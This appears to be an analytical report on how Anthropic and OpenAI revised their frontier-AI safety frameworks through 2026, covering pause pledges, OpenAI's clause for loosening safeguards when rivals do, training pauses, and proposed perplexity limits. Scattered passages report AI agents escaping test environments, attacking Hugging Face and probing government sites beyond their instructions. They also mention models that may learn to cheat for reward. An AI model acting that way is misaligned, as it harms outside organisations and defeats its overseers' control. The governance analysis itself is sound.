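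Anthropic issued four more versions by July 2026, and its policy page still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company may pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.2 let the Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 reduced the group of employees entitled to see unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people, and narrowed the threshold for automated research.

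That threshold is now met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would have without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely. Since the July change, steady progress does not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic said it wanted to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

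Within months, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that by METR's calculation the private figures implied progress at 1.97 times the earlier rate, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models.

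Anthropic could have waited for firmer evidence before making its announcement, which counts against the suspicion that it narrowed the definition four months earlier, in July, to avoid meeting it. But the announcement had much weaker consequences than it would have had under the 2025 policy. That policy required, at a minimum, security capable of stopping theft by states for any model able to dramatically accelerate AI progress, and Anthropic had to specify the safeguards before training or deploying one. Under version 3, Anthropic must carry out its own plan and have its reports reviewed. It must delay only if one of the two competitive conditions also holds.

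### Whether a lone pause defeats its purpose

Anthropic justifies the change with a collective action argument. It says that a developer that pauses alone lets less careful ones take the lead, that one company cannot put some safeguards in place by itself, and that regulation binding every developer was not enacted. Anthropic concludes that a promise to pause regardless of what others do could make the world less safe.

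The argument depends mostly on the claim about handing over the lead. For example, if Anthropic's next model carried a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, a rival's carried a 3% risk, and the two risks were independent, a pause by Anthropic would lower the total from about 4% to 3%. The pause would increase the total risk only if it raised the rival's risk above about 4%, perhaps because Anthropic fell behind and could no longer do safety research that the rival would have copied.

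The risks from Anthropic's models and a rival's may also overlap. Terrorists who want help with a biological weapon need only one unguarded model, so a pause by Anthropic prevents very little if a rival already offers one. This argument against pausing is fairly strong for misuse but much weaker for sabotage by Anthropic's own AI systems, which is no less dangerous when a rival is careless.

The risk of pausing also depends on how much less careful Anthropic's rivals are. SaferAI's reviewers had scored Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks almost equally, which gives little reason to think safety would collapse if OpenAI took the lead, though xAI's framework scored less than half as high. Anthropic gave up the pledge because of a forecast that a responsible developer might pause while others raced ahead. It wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

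Some safeguards are probably beyond one company, but that alone does not justify dropping a promise to pause. Anthropic had foreseen in 2023 that higher levels might need research breakthroughs, and had promised to pause if it could not meet the requirements. In May 2025 it still wrote of its listed safeguards, "We believe these safeguards are achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning." It may have learned otherwise in the following nine months. Even so, if nobody can build a safeguard, that is a reason to pause unless pausing while others continue makes matters worse, so this part of the case depends on the argument about the lead.

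Anthropic is only partly right about regulation. Williams and Freund note that company frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But California's law, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework while letting them choose the thresholds, so Anthropic cannot be sure that its rivals will stop where it does. The lack of a common standard makes an unconditional pledge harder to keep. Yet no such standard existed in 2023 either, and Anthropic did not make its promise conditional on one.

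Anthropic's argument therefore supports a narrower change than the one it made. The company could have kept an unconditional promise to pause over dangers that arise inside its own systems and made only its promises about misuse depend on what rivals do. Pausing would still have put it at a disadvantage in a close race, and it might have doubted that it would keep the promise, but its argument about overlapping risks does not justify dropping that promise.

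### Both a correction and a defection

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and in 2023 it expected to make "course corrections" to existing levels. But it also wrote that the scheme would ensure it always had guardrails governing the training and deployment of its next model. A reader could reasonably have expected Anthropic to change the levels but keep its pledge to pause.

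The timing gives some support to each side. Anthropic revised its pledge before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word, and it explained its reasons publicly. But the constraint was no longer remote. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing that threshold would not have required a pause, because the company already had the necessary security and needed only to add a written safety case. The next threshold was more demanding because it required protection against states, and within nine months Anthropic had declared that a similar threshold had been met.

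The new policy requires more disclosure than the old one but is much less demanding about pausing. Anthropic defected from its promise to pause by dropping it, but the defection is less blameworthy because the company was openly correcting a policy it had come to believe was unwise. The insider exclusion of May 2025 affected far less of the policy, but it is less plausible as a correction because Anthropic made it eight days before a launch.

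### Claude Mythos Preview and the delay of November 2026

In April 2026, about six weeks after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic voluntarily limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. The organisations were to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

The Responsible Scaling Policy does not appear to have required this decision. The 2025 version had no threshold for hacking and promised only continuing assessment that would consider phased releases. Version 3 did not add a threshold. The decision is consistent with version 3.1, which took effect that month and in which Anthropic said it remained free to hold models back for other reasons.

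In practice, the restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The public therefore got most of the capability, but not all of the hacking ability.

No reliable public figure exists for the revenue that Anthropic gave up in those two months. Its technical position probably made the delay less risky. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A company that far ahead can wait two months and may still be ahead. The episode shows that Anthropic would forgo some sales for safety without a rule requiring it, but it is weak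 evidence of what the company would do if it were behind.

Anthropic's second voluntary delay came when competitors were closer together. On 30 November it postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up half its lead.

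Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the decision as a pause in general releases. The distinction between pausing releases and pausing training matters commercially, since a company that delays only training can keep selling the models it already has. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

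The company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, closed 15.9% higher that day. Other news may have contributed, and one day's trading is weak evidence of what a longer pause would cost. But the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that markets make any delay by a single company too expensive.

Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, had declared earlier that month that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory, and that several prominent researchers accused it of hastening the arrival of self-improving AI. In his essay announcing the delay, Amodei proposed that every developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait on its own.

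## OpenAI's right to loosen safeguards if a rival does

Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain competitive situations. OpenAI took a different approach in April 2025, when it revised the Preparedness Framework, its safety framework from December 2023. It kept its promises to withhold dangerous models and halt their development, but added a clause that lets it loosen its safeguards if a rival does.

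### High and Critical capabilities

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each has a High and a Critical threshold.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
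| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research |

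Before OpenAI releases a model with High capability, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It also needs stronger security while it develops the model. A model with Critical capability needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough at that level.

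The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, judges whether safeguards are sufficient. Senior management can accept or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. Zach Stein-Perlman, the researcher who had criticised OpenAI's bounty programme, thought the revised framework was clearer than the old one. But he complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that a safeguard works, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

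The earlier version set a simpler limit, under which OpenAI said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). That limit also involved judgement, because OpenAI could add safeguards to lower a model's rating. The revision removed the "low" and "medium" levels. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, for reasons that Mowshowitz found unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

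### What the rival clause allows

The clause applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability, on three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
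- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI's announcement of the revision mentioned only a competitor that "releases" a high-risk system. Under the framework itself, a competitor could also trigger the clause with a model it uses only internally. The clause covers Critical capability, so OpenAI could arguably use it to relax the safeguards it requires during development as well as those for release. The clause does not commit OpenAI to restoring the old safeguards if the competitor later improves its own.

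### A hypothetical release

Suppose OpenAI has built a model with High cybersecurity capability, and a competitor then releases a similar model that often helps people attack computer systems. OpenAI wants to release its own model with less monitoring, which would make it cheaper to run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's monitoring for training and testing used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Monitoring for customers might use more or less.

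1. **OpenAI rates its own model.** It uses automated tests and, if the advisory group wants more evidence, experts. The group then makes a "holistic judgment". Outsiders normally see a summary of the results when OpenAI releases the model.
2. **OpenAI rates the competitor's model.** It can use the public version to test the model's abilities and see which requests it refuses. It can't easily see how the competitor monitors customers or protects the model's weights. OpenAI does not define rigorous confirmation or require an outsider to check its finding.
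3. **OpenAI estimates the added risk.** A second poorly guarded model may add little, unless it is better at some attacks or cheaper to use. OpenAI must decide how large an increase would be "meaningful", and outsiders would probably see only its conclusion.
4. **OpenAI chooses the new safeguards.** The advisory group recommends a level of monitoring and management decides. Outsiders would not see any disagreement unless someone disclosed it.
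5. **OpenAI announces the change.** Outsiders would learn that it had lowered its safeguards and receive some evidence that they were still better than the competitor's. OpenAI does not promise to publish enough detail for anyone to repeat the comparison.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI would know much less about a competitor's model than about its own.

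It is also unclear who would do this work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI said that the team remained.

The last condition is the easiest for outsiders to test, but even this would be difficult. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model refused 91.5% of a set of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model. If a competitor reported 80% on a different set of requests, nobody could tell from those figures which model was better protected.

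### No known use of the clause

OpenAI appears never to have invoked the clause, since it has made no known public acknowledgement of the kind the clause requires. Its most visible decision under the framework was to tighten its safeguards while a close competitor carried on. In August 2026 it slowed work on Astra because it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability. That month Anthropic said it would not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This was only a weak test of the clause, because Anthropic had safeguards of its own and OpenAI did not claim they were inadequate.

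Competitors can also influence OpenAI's safeguards when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. When the advisory group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and any public evidence of how those companies protect them. The group could conclude that weaker safeguards are sufficient because similar models are already available. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but the extra conditions in the rival clause do not apply to this assessment. Competitors may therefore have affected OpenAI's standards even if OpenAI has not announced a change under the clause.

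The clause appears unchanged. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. But on 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it released the model, still citing the existing framework. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

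Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development is debatable. It let some work on Astra continue under stricter controls, and it can argue that the security requirements it described in August were the Critical standard it had promised to specify. On a stricter reading of the promise, OpenAI should have stopped all further development until it had defined that standard.

OpenAI has a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It is OpenAI's framework under California's AI law and the public summary of the one it must have under the European Union's code. Its cybersecurity tiers closely match the High and Critical thresholds, but its rules on accepting risk contain no exception for careless competitors. OpenAI might therefore invoke the rival clause in its voluntary framework and still have to meet the standard in its legal one.

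### Why a conditional promise may be easier to believe

A company is unlikely to keep a safeguard indefinitely if doing so lets careless competitors take its customers. Investors and employees know this, so they may reasonably doubt an unconditional promise. A clause that lets the company loosen safeguards if a rival does makes the promise less demanding and therefore more believable. It also lets the company lower a safeguard openly, which is better than quietly ignoring its pledge.

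OpenAI's right to loosen its safeguards if a rival does might even discourage rivals from loosening theirs. In the earlier example of two developers, each earned 10 if both kept a safeguard and 6 if both dropped it. A developer that dropped it alone earned 14. Suppose these are quarterly earnings and one developer is considering dropping the safeguard.

- If both keep the safeguard all year, the developer earns 40.
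- If it drops the safeguard and its competitor follows after one quarter, it earns 14 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 32.
- If its competitor takes three quarters to follow, it earns 14 + 14 + 14 + 6 = 48.

The conditions on OpenAI's clause make it safer for the public but less useful as a threat. The prospect of retaliation deters a developer only if its competitor responds in less than half a year. OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts rigorously guards against a hasty decision, but it also slows the response. OpenAI also promises to remain more protective than its competitor, so it could match only part of the competitor's saving.

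### How safeguards could fall across the industry

The threat that rivals will loosen their safeguards in response doesn't deter a company that never intended to keep its own. If one developer releases dangerous models whatever its competitors do, every company with a clause like OpenAI's may have grounds to lower its standards. OpenAI's clause requires it to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless developer's, but they could end up only slightly stronger. The least careful developer would then largely determine how strong the other companies' safeguards are.

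Two companies could also loosen their safeguards in turn. If they agreed on one measure of protection, OpenAI's clause would make this difficult, because each company would have to stay more protective than the other. But safeguards take several forms. In this illustration, each company refuses some harmful requests and catches some of the remaining misuse through monitoring.

| Step | OpenAI refuses | OpenAI catches | Competitor refuses | Competitor catches |
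|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both have strong safeguards | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Competitor cuts monitoring | 90% | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| OpenAI relaxes refusals | 70% | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Competitor cuts monitoring again | 70% | 90% | 90% | 40% |

OpenAI can still claim to be more protective because it catches more misuse, while the competitor can claim the same because it refuses more requests. At the start, 1% of harmful requests got past both safeguards at each company. By the end, 3% do so at OpenAI and 6% at the competitor. OpenAI is still safer than the competitor, but three times as many harmful requests succeed there as before. The requirement not to increase overall risk should prevent this, but a company that assesses each step separately might consider every increase too small to matter.

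A rival clause is most defensible when an outside body can compare safeguards and decide whether a competitor's conduct justifies a change. OpenAI's conditions are better than none because they require disclosure and set a minimum, but OpenAI applies all of them itself.

Other companies have used similar terms:

- Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate, but not to remain more protective than the other developer.
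- Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that it might adopt some protections only if other developers adopted similar ones.
- Meta's "uniquely enable" test, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, could have a similar effect, because a competitor's equally dangerous model could mean that Meta's no longer met it.

### The promise of 20% of computing power

OpenAI had already struggled with a pledge that made no exception for rivals' actions. In July 2023 it set up a team to work on superalignment, the problem of keeping AI systems much more intelligent than people under human control. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Keeping the promise meant giving up scarce chips that OpenAI's product and research teams also wanted.

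OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, when the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Later that month Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

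Altman responded to Leike's criticism by agreeing that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" on safety. In August 2024 he wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", and presented this as its promise from July 2023. But the original promise was for research on controlling superintelligent AI. Under Altman's wording, OpenAI could also count work such as preventing misuse of its current products.

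OpenAI had four years to keep the original promise, so in 2024 it still had time to make up the shortfall. But dissolving the team made this much less likely, and OpenAI does not appear to have published how much computing power it provided. The available evidence suggests that OpenAI failed to keep the promise without saying so, then rewrote it.

The promise was for a fixed amount of computing power, so OpenAI's growth should have made it easier to keep. If OpenAI had 100 units in the first year and doubled its supply every year, it would have a total of 1,500 units over four years. Giving the team 20 units every year would take 80 of those, or about 5%. The team's difficulty in getting chips suggests that OpenAI's other projects took priority even as the promised amount became a smaller share of its supply.

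### Shorter safety tests

OpenAI revised the framework days after the Financial Times reported, in April 2025, that it had cut the time for safety testing. Staff and outside testers had only days to examine new models. Some had less than a week for o3, while outside testers had six months for GPT-4. People the newspaper interviewed said OpenAI was hurrying because of competition. Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions* linked the new clause about rivals to the scrutiny of shortened testing.

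OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. In the revised framework, OpenAI likewise wrote that it needed tests that could keep up with more frequent releases, and it made slower expert studies available when the advisory group asked for them.

Automation reasonably explains some of the reduction in testing time, since a computer can run thousands of tests overnight. But experts may need weeks to discover a new way of misusing a model. One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous abilities had emerged only after two months. OpenAI has never promised a minimum testing period in the framework, so it could shorten the tests without breaking a stated rule or invoking the rival clause.

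## OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 and the call for shared limits

OpenAI shortened its safety tests in 2025, but in 2026 it twice stopped training its most capable models without a promise from any rival to do the same. By the end of the year, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking for limits on every leading developer.

### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

Both pauses followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped from test environments or went beyond their instructions on other organisations' computer systems. The table combines OpenAI's statements with news reports.

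| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2026, with a wider slowdown reported on 18 August | 25 September 2026 |
| What stopped | Some training of frontier models | Training, testing and internal use of the most capable models |
| Condition for resuming | Stricter security requirements, described in August | Confidence that additional safeguards were in place |
| End | No clear date, but OpenAI released Astra on 3 September | 23 October 2026 |

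The first pause is hard to date. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) puts it in July, after the attack on Hugging Face became public. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. Two days later, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) described a slowdown in the development and release of new models. OpenAI may have stopped some training in July and widened the restrictions in August. It released Astra 16 days after Heath's report, and it is unknown how much sooner it would have done so without the pause.

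The second pause is more clearly defined. OpenAI announced it on Friday 25 September, saying that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed. Exactly four weeks later, it announced that it had resumed training after tightening security and cutting off internet access for frontier model training, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

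KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* describes what restarted more narrowly, as reinforcement learning and the internal use of OpenAI's most advanced models. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. If OpenAI kept pretraining its next model during those four weeks, it gave up less than the phrase "paused training" suggests.

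OpenAI named two specific changes before it resumed training, so it can fairly claim to have met its condition. But the condition was that OpenAI itself be confident, and nobody else could have required it to wait longer.

### Whether a pledge required the pauses

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework came closest to requiring the pauses, because it committed the company to halting development at the Critical threshold. In July OpenAI had not announced that any model had reached that threshold, so the first pause looks voluntary. By August it could not rule out that Astra had, which made the commitment relevant to the wider slowdown.

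The case for an obligation is stronger in late September, when OpenAI had already confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and so needed safeguards during development. An agent's escape during training is fairly good evidence that the safeguards have failed, so a strict reader could conclude that OpenAI had to stop. However, that decision belonged to the company's own managers, who three weeks earlier had judged the safeguards good enough to release Astra. In the statement Condon quotes, OpenAI tied its return to "additional safeguards" and did not mention a threshold.

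The pauses were therefore mostly discretionary. OpenAI was alarmed enough to stop without a clear rule requiring it, but it also had other strong reasons to stop. The incidents were public, some involved federal agencies, and lawmakers were pressing developers to slow down. A pledge matters more when only the company knows about a danger and stopping would please nobody outside it. The two pauses are weak evidence of what OpenAI would do in that case, so they do not show that pledges are unnecessary.

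A discretionary pause can also end at any time. If OpenAI had resumed after four days, critics could have called the decision reckless but would have struggled to show that it had broken a promise. The framework may still have helped by committing OpenAI to test for dangerous hacking ability, which gave managers a reason to take the August findings seriously.

### The "real competitive cost"

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", as The Rupture Brief (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*. OpenAI does not appear to have quantified this cost in revenue, customers or months of progress.

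OpenAI very likely lost some ground, because four weeks is a meaningful delay in such a close race. Stopping internal use probably hurt as well. Amodei wrote that month that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to help build the next generation of AI. If he is right, a company that stops using its best models loses research help as well as training time.

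No rival is known to have paused during those four weeks. Anthropic announced the delay to its own next model on 30 November, more than five weeks after OpenAI had resumed. Anthropic had previously said it expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier did so too and there were systems for verifying compliance, as quoted in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. OpenAI had stopped alone and the verification systems did not exist, so Anthropic could keep training without breaking its word.

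There are also reasons to think the pause set OpenAI back only modestly. The company could move engineers and chips to other projects and keep selling the models it had already released. Its models were still competing for first place afterwards, which suggests the pause did no lasting damage, although nobody can know how strong they would have been with four more weeks of training. Another serious incident might have harmed the company more than the pause did.

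OpenAI also had a reason to emphasise what it sacrificed by pausing. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the company mentioned the pause while arguing that the industry needs shared rules so that cautious developers are not left behind. Experts interviewed by the Russian business outlet BFM.ru about the September announcement doubted that OpenAI would really give its competitors time and suspected a publicity motive (*OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили*). The pause then lasted a month, which is some evidence against the first doubt. Even if OpenAI wanted publicity, the pause could still have been a real sacrifice, since companies often pay for good publicity.

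### Amodei's three steps

Earlier that month, Amodei (2026) had set out his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He defined pacing as making sure that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it. He did not ask anyone to halt training. He wanted to slow down because progress had sped up since the summer and because of the attack on Hugging Face, which he thought every frontier company should treat as if it had happened to them. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

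He proposed three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this alone and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
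3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic could take only the first step on its own, and that step puts a company in a race at the least disadvantage. Evaluators can report that a company is going too fast, but their presence does not slow it down. The limits on speed are in the second and third steps, which both depend on other people agreeing.

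Amodei also explained why he had not supported a slowdown in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking for one. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so he thought researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. This answers the common objection that developers would waste a pause. It also suggests that a pause can be judged by the safety work the company completed before it resumed. The publicly known measures from OpenAI's September pause are tighter security and the removal of internet access during training, which limit the harm a badly behaved model can do but don't improve its behavior.

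### Why competitors cannot simply agree to slow down

Two developers that would both rather keep a safeguard could agree to keep it, but US antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their benefits. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

A joint slowdown looks bad under the usual antitrust tests. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, told the federal antitrust agencies in 2026 that the central question about a collaboration is whether it is likely to hurt consumers. It listed restricting output and suppressing innovation among the ways a collaboration can do this. Companies that agreed to delay better models would be doing something close to both, even if their motive was safety.

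Within days of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI down (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argued that the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable. They did not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

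The complaint is only an allegation, and statements by several chief executives that AI should slow down do not prove that they made a deal. The law leaves each company free to slow down alone, as OpenAI did six days after Fortune's report. It mainly discourages companies from promising one another that they will all slow down, a promise that would make slowing down less of a competitive disadvantage.

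Felstead (2025) had warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny might deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing, sharing information and pooling resources. A related article in Lawfare proposes legal safe harbours and suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. These changes would help most with research and less with a slowdown, which directly delays products that customers want.

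AI companies asked for much more. They approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term means protecting a market position from challengers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed their own structure for safety talks in the meantime.

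The suspicion is reasonable when the exemption is broad, because companies could use it to coordinate on matters unrelated to safety. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But slowing only the leading companies would not protect that advantage, because smaller companies would find it easier to catch up. A narrow exemption, covering only specified safety measures and supervised by a government agency, would address much of the objection.

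### OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman asked developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

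The proposal would have based the first limit on whether people could still monitor what models do. According to Constantin, it did not specify where that limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to one that did not. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His criticism is accurate about the text as it stood, since a developer could endorse both principles and continue at full speed. It is harsh for an opening proposal to competitors, who would have to negotiate the details anyway. The stop-and-assist clause of 2018 has the same weakness as the proposal.

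OpenAI suggested perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. A lower score means better predictions. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

Pachocki had published OpenAI's figures on 22 November. The company measures loss on private code that it keeps out of its training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when their loss reached about 0.76. If the loss is calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, this is like narrowing a choice from 2.7 equally likely fragments to 2.1. Under his proposal, developers would promise not to go below a certain loss until their methods for monitoring AI had reached a specified milestone.

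Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the disclosure, which Pachocki admitted would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Mowshowitz thought perplexity was a good candidate for one of several measures. He also quotes a commentator from METR who doubted that perplexity was the right measure but preferred it to a limit on computing power. A company that finds more efficient methods can build a better model with the same number of chips, and a limit on chips would not reflect that improvement.

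### The dispute over perplexity

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three problems with using it as a limit.

- **It misses much of what makes a model capable.** OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904. Yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, because o1 improved after pretraining.
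- **It is easy to game.** Each company measures loss on its own code, so the figures are not comparable. A company close to the limit could, for example, switch to code that is harder to predict, and its loss would rise without any change to the model.
- **It could push developers towards more reinforcement learning.** If a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into the later stage. Kaplan warned that this "may be a more dangerous path". One reason to worry is that a model rewarded for high scores may learn to cheat to get them.

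Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among models that anyone can download, scores on a combined benchmark index rose 52% as fast at fixed perplexity as they did at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). At that rate, if the best models would normally gain ten points in a year, they would still gain about five with perplexity frozen.

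A limit might therefore halve the speed of progress at most, assuming the result also applies to the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov considers far from certain. The reduction could be smaller, because companies would work harder on everything the limit did not cover. Halving the speed would still be a large change, so perplexity could still be a useful measure, but the estimate supports Kaplan's view that it needs other measures alongside it. Pachocki had also written of limits based on "other measurements".

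An outside body could solve part of the comparability problem by testing every company's models on the same secret text. The body would need access to unreleased models, and Kaplan suggested a role for evaluators working inside the companies. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt the common limits individually. This might carry less legal risk than a formal agreement, but it would leave each company free to drop its limit if a rival did not follow.

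### Amodei's case for legislation

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published the same day as OpenAI's proposal, argues that voluntary limits are not enough because only law can make every company comply. Amodei outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. A law would also remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies would be following a legal requirement rather than making an agreement with each other.

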